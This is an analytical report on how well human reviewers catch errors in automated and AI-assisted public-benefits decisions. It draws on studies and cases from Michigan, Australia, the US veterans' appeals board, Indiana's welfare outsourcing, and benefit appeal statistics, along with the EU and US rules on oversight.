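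On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, while a wrong one lowered it by about 45 points. A chatbot would therefore have to be right about 81% of the time on these questions to avoid lowering accuracy overall. This figure is rough because only four of the questions were easy. Across all 35 questions, a chatbot would have to be right only about a third of the time, because the caseworkers knew so few of the answers to begin with. This pattern is worrying because a reviewer is most likely to spot an error where she already knows the rule, and wrong suggestions did the most harm on those questions.

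Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was 0.04, close to zero. They agreed with inaccurate chatbots about as often as with accurate ones. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still rejected some of its advice and answered only 65% of hard questions correctly.

The study setting probably made errors harder to catch than they would be in an office. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, and participants had no case file to consult. About 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers' attention is also divided in ordinary work.

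In a Colorado trial reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave eight unemployment adjudicators, who decide claims, a tool that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators worked on historical claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts. Six of the agency's quality staff and senior managers compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no clear difference in quality.

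This trial did not measure whether adjudicators caught wrong decisions, but it has two lessons for trials that do. All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful, so staff approval is a poor guide to whether an aid improves their work. Quality staff also preferred the drafts adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the ones the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer several possible reasons: the volunteers may have been unusually skilled, they had no backlog to clear, or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. If either of the last two explanations is right, a short trial of human review will overstate how many errors the same staff would catch in an ordinary week.

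### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 financial crisis, and state auditors found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which from October 2013 identified suspected fraud and assessed penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement.

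An honest claimant could be accused of fraud because employers report wages by the quarter, which has 13 weeks, while claimants certify their earnings weekly. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for five weeks, loses her job and correctly reports no earnings for the remaining eight. If the agency spreads her $5,000 over the whole quarter, she appears to have earned about $385 in each of the eight weeks when she claimed benefits, so her truthful reports look like fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a similar way.

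According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state first re-examined 22,427 of the fully automated findings and found that 93% were wrong. The fund that received fraud penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million. In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings and gave all fraud decisions to trained staff, who were to contact the claimant or employer where necessary.

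The agency then turned to roughly 28,000 findings that had involved staff to some degree. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by early May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

Robert Charette reported the completed count in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2018. The agency had found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings with some human involvement. The groups differ in size from those in the agency's May statement, so the agency may have reclassified some cases. The 93% figure, which most people still quote, describes only the first batch.

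Staff involvement did not necessarily halve the error rate. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals chose decisions for quality review at random, but nobody randomly assigned these cases to the two groups, so staff may have handled cases with stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The agency also didn't explain what "some level of staff involvement" consisted of. Even with staff involved, more than two in five findings were judged wrong when they were reviewed.

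The agency's reasons for the 6,872 reversals help to explain this. In 72% of them, the original finding rested on averaged quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. A staff member who checked such a case against the agency's own methods would have confirmed the finding. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained information it had never had, and in 7.5%, relevant information arrived after the original decision. In these 94.5% of reversals, either the agency's method was at fault or the original file was incomplete, so a more careful reading of the same file would have corrected few of them.

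The reversals may overstate how many people were innocent. When a finding depended on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't. Some of those claimants may have hidden earnings from the state, even though it had no acceptable evidence of this.

Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 40,000 people were falsely accused. The state garnished wages and seized tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) traces the legal remedies from a 2017 settlement and change in the law, through a 2022 ruling that allowed victims to seek damages, to a final settlement in January 2024. The final settlement paid $20 million to about 3,000 people.

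### Australia's missing decision

In Australia, staff had a real decision to make, but only part of the one the law required. People on income support must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, those who repeatedly fail without a valid reason enter a "penalty zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, the government cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

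Before a payment is cancelled, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Under the law until April 2022, the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled if there was no such excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and from then on the official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. It might not be for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

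Nobody changed the software, so the system still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains. The process had no point at which officials could decide against cancelling, and they did not consider whether to cancel on their own initiative.

The employment department, which was responsible for the policy, told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff had assumed that the department's lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Quality checks at both agencies missed the problem.

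The system cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way before the head of the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. A further 45 people lost their payments automatically after that pause, because their cancellations came under a different section of the same Act, and the department did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September. Both agencies have accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025).

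All 964 were wrongful terminations in the sense used here, because the agencies left out a step that the law required. Had officials taken that step properly, they might still have cancelled many of the payments, and there is no way to work out how many. A second official who checked only whether the first had judged the excuse correctly could have made no mistakes in that check and still approved every unlawful cancellation.

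### What the law requires of human review

The European Union's AI Act treats AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, the system's provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Another article requires the agency using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In July 2026, the EU postponed the start of these duties for benefits systems to 2 December 2027.

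The Act may not cover much of the software described here, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Many fixed-rule eligibility systems would fit that description, and a system like the Australian one might too if a European agency ran it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It covers both fixed rules and machine learning. One exception lets a government authorise fully automated benefits decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. European regulators have said that an agency can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit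 score can count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget replaced its 2024 guidance on federal agencies' use of AI with memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions about access to government benefits. Agencies must test such a system before use, monitor it, train its operators, provide for human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum binds federal agencies but not the states, which run Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment insurance. Claimants in those programmes depend mainly on older rules about notices and hearings.

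None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An agency could formally comply by assigning a trained official with full authority to every case, even if she caught only one error in ten.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that such policies can be worse than having none. According to Dedyaev's summary of the findings, the oversight often provides no meaningful control, and the reviewer may legitimise the system's output instead of correcting it.

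Green's argument starts from the premise that people are poor at spotting a machine's mistakes. If that is true, a rule requiring human review does little to protect claimants, but it gives the agency a reason to adopt a system it could not defend on its own merits, because the agency can answer doubts about accuracy by pointing to the reviewer. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who approved the decision rather than on those who bought or designed the system. Green argues that before adopting a system, agencies should have to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

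Michigan's experience partly supports him. In 2015 the agency's remedy was to have trained staff make every fraud decision, yet the later review overturned nearly half of the earlier findings in which staff had been involved. Under the new arrangement, staff were also to contact claimants and employers when they needed more information, which addressed the missing evidence but wouldn't have corrected the wage averaging. The hotline study counts against his premise, because staff there recognised bad scores more often than they would have by chance.

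In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to blanket oversight rules, that the rules ignore how much the risks vary. Software that checks whether a form is blank doesn't need the same safeguards as software that denies a claim. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and delay payments, and the existing human process is often slow and inaccurate too. They recommend matching the scrutiny to the system's autonomy, regularly checking a random sample of its outputs, and testing the person and the machine together.

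That is also a reply to Green, because it treats poor review as a design problem that an agency can measure and fix. Both sides call for evidence that review works, but Green would make the agency produce it before using the system. Martin and colleagues put more weight on pilots and monitoring, which means some claimants will be subject to the system's decisions while the agency is still learning how good they are.

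### Ways to test a reviewer

The most direct test of whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. An agency takes files with known correct answers, makes some of the machine's decisions wrong, and mixes the files into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. If they correct 12 of 20, the estimate is still 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The agency must also make sure that no planted decision reaches a real household.

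The main weakness of testing reviewers with planted errors is that staff can plant only the errors they have thought of. A test that uses mistyped wages shows little about whether reviewers would notice a missing disability record. Reviewers may also search harder if they suspect a test, or if the planted errors make mistakes more common than usual.

An agency can instead have a second person decide the case from the evidence without seeing the machine's answer. Automation bias can't affect that decision, and comparing the two results may reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. But it takes as much work as deciding the case again, and a disagreement shows only that at least one answer is wrong. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers without a chatbot were right less than half the time on difficult questions, so someone with more expertise would have to settle each dispute. The two answers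 can also agree and both be wrong. A second Michigan official following the agency's practice would also have averaged the wages.

Time per case is easy to record and can show when officials are approving decisions without reviewing them. An official who approves 300 terminations in an hour has averaged 12 seconds on each and can't have read the files. A longer time is weaker evidence that she reviewed the files carefully, because she may have spent it waiting for a screen to load. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with chatbot suggestions and 38 without, even though their accuracy differed widely.

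The override rate is the share of the machine's decisions that reviewers change. Dedyaev uses it to judge whether human oversight is real or nominal, and a rate of zero over thousands of cases is a bad sign unless the machine is nearly perfect. Above zero, the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the machine was wrong. Suppose two reviewers each examine 1,000 proposed terminations, of which 100 are wrong. The first overrides 50 wrong terminations, while the second overrides 10 wrong ones and 40 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first caught 50% of the machine's errors and the second caught 10%. The second also continued benefits for 40 people who didn't qualify.

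Wisconsin's figures have the same limitation. Staff corrected something in 25% of the cases the state's tool flagged, but nobody can say how many errors they missed without rechecking the other 75%.

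## Evidence from adding reviewers and from removing caseworkers

Catch rates and override rates describe reviewers' work, but they don't show whether claimants are better off. That requires comparing the outcomes of similar cases with and without a particular kind of human involvement. Two American programmes allow such a comparison. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals gave a random selection of draft decisions to a second reader. Indiana took local caseworkers away from welfare applicants in some counties and kept them in others. Both are natural experiments, meaning that officials created the comparison while running a programme and researchers analysed it later.

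### A second reader for randomly chosen drafts

A veteran who disagrees with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about a benefit, usually disability compensation, can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals and, if the Board also rules against them, to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court may uphold or reverse the Board's decision, but most often it remands the case, sending it back to the Board for further work and a new decision. A remand doesn't give the veteran the benefit, and it prolongs a process that can take years.

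The Board set up its quality review programme in 1998 to measure accuracy and reduce remands. A team of full-time staff attorneys reviewed 5–10% of judges' drafts, chosen at random. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) tests whether the programme worked, using the Board's records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office.

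Because drafts were selected for review at random, hard cases, careless judges and persistent lawyers appear in roughly equal proportions among reviewed and unreviewed drafts. Any sizeable difference in later outcomes is therefore likely to come from the review. If supervisors had instead sent the hardest drafts for review, veterans might have appealed the reviewed decisions more often because the cases were harder, which would have made review look harmful even if it helped.

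Ho and colleagues found that veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and that the court remanded both kinds of decision at about the same rate. In the working paper, they reported the same result for reversals.

They describe their estimates as precise, so the study is less likely to have missed a real benefit than a small one would be. As a rough illustration, suppose staff reviewed 30,000 of the 600,000 drafts and veterans appealed 8% of all decisions. Chance alone would rarely make the appeal rates for reviewed and unreviewed drafts differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points, so a fall from 8% to 7% would have been easy to detect.

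The comparison can't detect improvements that affected reviewed and unreviewed drafts equally. A judge who learned from one memorandum might have written better decisions in later cases, whether or not those were reviewed. Judges might also have taken more care with every draft because any of them could be selected. The study therefore measures the effect of review on the reviewed draft, but doesn't show whether the programme made judges better at their jobs.

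### How decisions passed review and failed in court

For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate, meaning that reviewers recorded no error in that share of sampled drafts. But when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, SIEPR's account of the study. SIEPR is the Stanford institute where Daniel Ho is a senior fellow.

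These percentages conflict less than they appear to because they describe different groups of cases. The Board says veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appealed 80 out of every 1,000 and the court remanded 80% of those, there would be 64 remands, or 6.4% of all decisions. A Board that was 94% accurate could have that many remands. However, passing review should have made a remand much less likely, and a remand rate of nearly three-quarters suggests that review did little to prevent remands.

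By the same figures, the programme could have prevented few appeals even if every correction had worked. Suppose reviewers object to 60 drafts in 1,000, and veterans would have appealed 8% of those 60, or about five. If the judges correct all 60 and nobody appeals them, appeals fall from 80 to 75 per 1,000. The fall could be larger if veterans were especially likely to appeal the drafts with recorded errors, but reviewers would probably have had to object to many more drafts to reduce appeals substantially.

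The Board had a reason to avoid that, because every error its reviewers recorded lowered its accuracy rate. SIEPR reports that such performance measures affected the agency's funding and that its reviewers were extremely deferential when counting errors. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design", since meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Ames told SIEPR that the Board was using some of its most talented attorneys to produce "an essentially arbitrary number".

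The definition of an error could change that number by several points. In 2002, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated that the Board's accuracy rate for fiscal 2001 would have been 92% instead of 87% if the Board had not counted format errors in decisions. GAO thought the lower figure understated the Board's accuracy, because the court would not send back a case over its format. That is a reasonable argument for excluding format errors, but excluding them raises the accuracy rate without improving any decisions.

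The reported accuracy rate also stayed high while judges worked much faster. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. That rate was a poor way to check whether judges made more mistakes as they sped up.

### What GAO found later, and the Board's reply

By the time of GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), reviewers were checking roughly 300 drafts a month against checklists, looking only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". They could send a judge feedback only if a majority of the review attorneys and their chief agreed that the problem met the Board's definition of an error. The judge could still decline to correct it. In fiscal 2022, the team found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts for appeals under rules introduced in 2019. The Board reported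 91.9% accuracy for these appeals, just short of its 92% goal.

From fiscal 2019 to 2022, the court partly or fully remanded more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the remand reasons in the Board's records were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings or conclusions. Whether an explanation is adequate is often a matter of judgement, so a reviewer who can flag only undebatable errors could follow the checklist and still pass a decision that the court would send back.

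GAO also found that the Board didn't track whether judges corrected the errors in their drafts before sending the decisions to veterans. One official calculated the accuracy rates, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for fiscal 2019 and 2020, so GAO couldn't verify the rates for those years.

In its reply, the Board objected to treating remands as a measure of quality. Most remands come from joint motions, in which the veteran's representative and VA's lawyers agree to send the case back and the court's clerk approves this without a judge examining the case. The Board called the opinions behind these motions subjective. It also pointed out that the court reverses only one or two dozen of the 7,000 to 9,000 appeals it receives each year. However, court officials told GAO that joint motions generally involve an acknowledgement that VA made a factual or legal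 error or needs more information.

Like the Board, Ridgway and Ames (2018) criticise the court's approach. In *Misunderstanding Chenery*, they argue that it rests on a misreading of administrative law and that much of the court's work is wasted as a result. If they are right, the 80% remand rate is a weaker measure of the quality of the Board's decisions than it appears. This problem affects the randomised comparison less, because reviewed and unreviewed decisions went to the same court. But if many remands had little to do with the quality of the decisions, even excellent review might not have prevented them.

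The Board accepted GAO's recommendation to monitor corrections and agreed in principle to improve its calculations and study the causes of errors. Since December 2024 it has had a written procedure that gives judges 10 days to say whether they will make a correction. Officials told GAO that judges agree to most corrections. This makes it less likely that judges are ignoring the reviewers, but it doesn't show that the reviewers find the errors that matter to veterans or to the court.

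As of March 2025, GAO still listed two recommendations as open. It wants the Board to finish its plan for investigating the causes of common errors and remands, and to study whether different judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board rejects the study as a threat to judges' independence. GAO answers that the study could reveal shared misunderstandings of the law without forcing judges to agree.

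### How much applies to decisions made by software

People wrote the drafts in this study, so automation bias can't explain why review failed. The reviewers were experienced lawyers who saw each draft before it took effect and could examine its reasoning. Benefits agencies often require far less than this when they add a reviewer. The Board's experience suggests that training and early access to a decision may not be enough to make review work.

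The agency's incentives could cause the same trouble when software makes the decision instead of a judge. If a benefits agency publishes an accuracy rate that counts only undebatable errors, its reviewers have a reason to leave doubtful closures alone. Disagreeing with the software's decision may also take them more work than approving it, as it might for the Dutch caseworkers who use Avola.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to benefits decisions. A wrong income figure is easier to identify than a weak legal explanation, so a benefits reviewer with the pay slips might catch more errors than the Board's attorneys did. Finding one system fault can also let the agency correct thousands of cases at once, an opportunity the Board's reviewers rarely had. But reviewers who use the same faulty method or data as the software may approve all of those cases, as could happen with Michigan's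 averaged wages.

The outcomes differ too. The Board mostly handled disputes over disability compensation, and Ho and colleagues measured whether veterans appealed and what the court did, not how many eligible people lost a benefit. The results are strong evidence against assuming that extra review always reduces appeals, but another agency couldn't use them to estimate what share of wrongful terminations a review would catch.

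### Indiana moves welfare work to call centres

In December 2006, Indiana awarded IBM a 10-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise its welfare system. The state wanted to save money, reduce fraud and let people apply online or by phone. Previously, each family had a local caseworker who guided them through the process. State officials worried that these personal relationships invited fraud. In one case, a caseworker had conspired with church members to steal $62,000.

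About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Workers received tasks from a computerised queue instead of handling a set of families, and applicants spoke to someone different each time they called. The state kept authority over final eligibility decisions. Much of the change involved moving human work to a central office and dividing it into separate tasks, although Wu and Meyer (2023) describe it as automation in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*.

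The new system reached 12 counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more that May. By then it covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties and 48% of the state's welfare caseload. Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009 because the system was performing badly, which left Wu and Meyer with 33 counties that had never switched.

Comparing enrolment before and after the change would have been misleading, because the Great Recession was pushing more people to apply. The study instead used difference-in-differences, which uses the trend in counties that kept their caseworkers to estimate what would have happened in the other counties without the change. Suppose SNAP enrolment rises from 10,000 to 11,000 in the counties that kept their caseworkers but falls from 10,000 to 9,350 in the counties that switched. Enrolment in the second group has fallen by 6.5%. But if it would otherwise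 have risen to 11,000, the new system reduced it by 1,650, or 15%.

That 15% matches Wu and Meyer's estimate for SNAP one year after the switch. Medicaid enrolment was 4% lower than it would otherwise have been. The largest fall, 24%, was in Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives cash to poor families with children.

The comparison is valid only if enrolment in the two groups of counties would have followed similar paths without IBM. Counties that switched were generally poorer, smaller and more rural than the others, partly because the state had avoided starting in its most populous areas. Wu and Meyer excluded the two largest counties, which include Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area. In the remaining counties, SNAP enrolment in the two groups had followed nearly parallel paths for 18 years before the switch, through recessions and booms. Unemployment continued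 to follow a similar path in both groups after the switch.

Several other checks support the SNAP result. Wu and Meyer got similar estimates when they added counties in neighbouring states to the comparison, and when they excluded places hit by floods in 2008. They also built a "synthetic Indiana" from other states whose earlier SNAP enrolment had resembled Indiana's. At its lowest, Indiana's enrolment was about 10% below this benchmark. A 15% fall in 48% of the caseload would lower the state total by only about 7%, so both methods show a fall but differ on its size.

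The Medicaid estimate is less certain. IBM's system was introduced in groups of neighbouring counties, which may have shared other influences on enrolment. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the SNAP and TANF results weakened but remained statistically significant at the 10% level, while the short-term Medicaid result was no longer significant at that level.

### Why renewals did so much damage

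Enrolment can fall because fewer people join or because more people leave. Wu and Meyer followed individual records to separate the two. In a typical month, the share of people not on a programme who joined it fell by 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points in all three programmes. The share of recipients leaving each month rose by 1.05 percentage points in TANF and 0.74 in SNAP, but barely changed in Medicaid.

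At these rates, in a county of 100,000 people with 9,000 on SNAP, about 67 more people would leave the programme each month and 27 to 46 fewer would join. SNAP's losses therefore came mainly from people who were already enrolled, while Medicaid's smaller loss came mostly from people who never enrolled.

The frequency of renewals helps explain the difference. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while SNAP recipients renewed every 6 to 12 months and Medicaid recipients usually once a year. The system could lose a document or reject a form at each renewal. Medicaid enrollees may also have had more help, since hospitals and doctors benefit when their patients have insurance.

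Wu and Meyer also compared the programmes among people who were receiving all three benefits before the switch. Over three years, the system reduced this group's TANF enrolment by 11.5%, its SNAP enrolment by 4.2% and its Medicaid enrolment by almost nothing. Since these were the same people, the gap between programmes can't be explained by TANF recipients being more vulnerable or struggling more with any paperwork. If a state's renewal process is unreliable, this is a bad sign for the adults there who will soon have to renew Medicaid twice a year under H.R. 1.

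Problems in the process made a missed step more likely. IBM required people to resubmit documents that the state had previously held only on paper. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had been lost. Workers often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and denial notices didn't identify what was wrong. Some call-centre workers recommended early denials to make their work appear timely. Wu and Meyer take much of this account from court documents and Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, and their enrolment data can't show how much each problem contributed.

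### Who lost benefits

On average, the system screened out less needy people at application and needier people at renewal. Among new SNAP recipients, average income over the previous three years was 8.9% lower than it would have been without the change, and the disability rate was 6.7% higher. Those who left SNAP at renewal had 7.9% lower incomes, were more likely to be disabled and had been receiving benefits for longer than the people who would otherwise have left.

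Wu and Meyer suggest that burdensome procedures drive away people with little need, who may decide that a small benefit isn't worth the trouble, and people with serious difficulties, who may be unable to complete the steps. The first group is more common among applicants and the second among those renewing. The average SNAP recipient became slightly needier after the switch, so an official who looked only at the people still enrolled might have thought the system was directing help better.

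The share of Indiana's SNAP cases with overpayments also fell sharply after 2008 compared with the national figure. Wu and Meyer think some of the less needy people kept out were probably ineligible. Overpayments could therefore have fallen while poorer recipients were losing help at renewal. Today's payment error rate (PER) is a poor guide to wrongful terminations for the same reason.

The study does not establish how much of the 15% fall in SNAP enrolment came from wrongful terminations. The researchers did not re-decide individual cases, and someone with a low income might have been ineligible for another reason. The evidence that many eligible people lost benefits is the sharp losses at renewal, the greater need of those who left, and the records of unprocessed documents, taken together.

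### What happened when caseworkers returned

Indiana asked IBM for a corrective plan in March 2009 and agreed to one in July. In December it ended the contract and adopted a mixed system, which kept some of the new technology but moved eligibility work back to local offices and gave people more chances to meet a caseworker.

The timing makes it hard to credit the recovery to caseworkers alone. SNAP enrolment in the affected counties began to recover around the time IBM revised its work, before the state ended the contract, and the recovery slowed after IBM left. TANF took longer to turn around, and its gap reached a low point ten quarters after the initial switch. Medicaid recovered only modestly.

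Four years after Indiana ended IBM's system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the affected counties than in the comparison counties. SNAP enrolment was 3% lower, though chance could explain that difference. The TANF gap had disappeared. TANF has strict time limits, so most of the people receiving it when IBM arrived would have left by then anyway, and new families had taken their place. The lasting Medicaid gap is consistent with people giving up on coverage after a bad experience, but it loses statistical significance when the analysis allows for shared conditions among neighbouring counties.

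The Indiana evidence therefore tests an entire way of running welfare offices. Families lost a caseworker who knew them and got a call centre where calls often went unanswered. The state also changed its document rules and became less tolerant of mistakes. Any one of these changes could have reduced enrolment, and some may have made others worse. For example, a lost pay slip matters more when the family can't reach anyone to discuss it. Because the same counties received all the changes together, comparing them with other counties can't separate the effect of each change.

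State officials in Indiana kept the formal power to decide eligibility, so the study can't isolate the effect of removing a final human check or show how many wrongful terminations such a check prevents. It also can't show that a well-run remote system would do the same harm, or that adding caseworkers to such a system would produce gains as large as Indiana's losses.

### Checking a file and helping to complete it

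The two studies support a distinction between checking a draft decision and helping to gather the evidence for it, which the phrase "human oversight" tends to obscure. The Board's attorneys took a second look at a draft after the evidence was in place, while Indiana's caseworkers could help families provide evidence by telling them which document was missing, explaining a form or arranging another interview. An agency that replaces such help with a reviewer at the end changes the kind of work its staff do, even if their number stays the same.

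An Indiana woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. According to the state's lawsuit against IBM, she called to explain but still lost her benefits. If her file recorded only the missed interview, a second reviewer could have confirmed the closure without making an arithmetic or policy error. To prevent the closure, someone had to act on her call and reschedule the interview.

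## What appeals reveal about wrong decisions, and what they miss

Appeals can expose errors that pre-decision review misses. The Indiana woman who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital had a right to appeal. At a hearing, she or someone speaking for her could have explained where she was, which a reviewer might never have learned from the file. An agency that studies its reversals together may also find that one system fault caused several of them.

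### From one reversal to a corrected rule

Suppose an agency's system has not registered a man's disability, as reportedly happened to Marie Noon. The agency ends his health coverage, he appeals, and the hearing officer restores it. The reversal helps other people only if the agency learns from it. Someone records the reason in standard wording, such as "disability missing from record". An analyst groups reversals by the rule or data source involved and notices that this reason has appeared 30 times since a software update in March. Someone with authority over the software then has it corrected.

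Appeals can leave no record of why a decision was wrong. Many people never appeal. Others appeal, but the agency concedes before the hearing, which restores the benefit without a ruling to study. A hearing officer who relies on the same mistaken policy manual as the agency will uphold the decision.

The recorded reason may also be too vague to use. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council reviews decisions by the agency's disability judges and codes its reasons for sending cases back. The agency's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC on Remands of RRs* lists the most common ones since fiscal 2010. One reason, which made up 3% of those cited in fiscal 2018, was that a judge had dismissed a case because the claimant failed to appear, although the notice had gone to the wrong address or person. A manager who sees that can check how offices update addresses.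 In fiscal 2022 the most common reason, at 10%, was "special case processing", from which a manager can learn almost nothing. "New evidence", another frequent reason, could mean that the claimant's health had worsened or that the agency had never asked for her hospital records.

When few people appeal, an analyst may have too few reversals to see a pattern. If an agency closes 10,000 cases a month and a fault affects one in 500, it wrongly cuts off 20 people a month. If 5% of them appeal, the analyst sees one reversal a month from that fault, mixed in with all the others.

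Even an analyst who finds the fault may be unable to fix it. The appeals office may have no authority over the software, and the state may have to pay a contractor to change it. The officials who wrote the policy may also think the hearing officers are wrong.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Appeals are a poor measure of how often an agency makes mistakes. Suppose an agency ends 10,000 people's benefits and 1,000 of those terminations are wrong. If 5% of the people wrongly cut off appeal, and 1% of the other 9,000 do, there are 50 valid appeals and 90 invalid ones. If all the valid appeals succeed and the rest fail, claimants win 50 of 140 appeals, or about 36%, although only 10% of the terminations were wrong.

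The overturn rate is therefore 36%, while the true error rate is 10%. A newspaper might use the overturn rate to report that the agency gets more than a third of its decisions wrong, but that rate covers only people who appealed. The agency might reply that successful appeals amount to only 0.5% of its terminations, which is accurate but would be the error rate only if everyone who didn't appeal had been correctly cut off.

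Appeal outcomes are subject to selection bias, and its size depends on who appeals. Someone who knows that her new salary is far above the limit has little reason to appeal. Someone with a strong case may also not appeal if she is ill, never received the notice or can't find a lawyer. Marie Noon got her Medicaid denial overturned with an attorney's help, which many people in her position don't have.

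Procedural denials are especially likely to be missing from appeal data. A person who lost Medicaid over a late form can usually still send it in, so an appeal would be extra work. The agency then records a late form or a new application rather than an appeal. If it looks only at appeals, it may conclude that miscalculated income is its main problem even if most of its wrongful terminations result from lost letters.

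Jerry Mashaw, an American legal scholar, drew on his study of Social Security disability claims to argue more broadly for what he called the "management side of due process". *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) summarises his reasoning. Appeals are burdensome, so they reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, and an agency that relies on them for correction will leave most of its errors in place. Accuracy, fairness and timeliness depend on how the whole system performs, and managers have to monitor it continuously instead of waiting for individuals to complain.

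The argument is persuasive on the numbers, since even a perfect appeals process in the example above leaves 950 of the 1,000 wrongful terminations uncorrected. But an agency's own monitoring can fail too, as the quality reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. A hearing officer or court outside the agency's chain of command has less reason to protect the agency's accuracy rate. Agencies can use appeals to find out what kinds of mistakes they make, and a random sample of all terminations to estimate how common those mistakes are.

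### How many people appeal, and how long they wait

In Britain, people can appeal decisions about disability, unemployment and other benefits to an independent tribunal. Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* reports the official figures for January to March 2026. Claimants lodged 45,000 appeals, 32% more than a year earlier. The tribunal closed 28,000 appeals, of which 59% went to a hearing. Claimants won 60% of the appeals that were heard.

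That means roughly 9,900 people won at a hearing, or about 35% of everyone whose appeal the tribunal closed. The other appeals ended without a hearing, for instance because the claimant withdrew or the benefits department changed its decision first, so some of those claimants also got what they wanted. Neither percentage is an error rate for benefits decisions, because the tribunal's figures don't include people who never appealed.

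In the United States, someone who loses before a Social Security disability judge can ask the Appeals Council to review the decision and can then go to federal court. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that 37% of eligible cases went to the Council in fiscal 2014. The Council granted review in 16% of the cases it closed. These figures suggest that it granted review in about six of every 100 decisions that claimants could have challenged. Claimants took only 14% of the cases eligible for federal court to that stage. Veterans take fewer than 8% of decisions by the Board of Veterans' Appeals to court.

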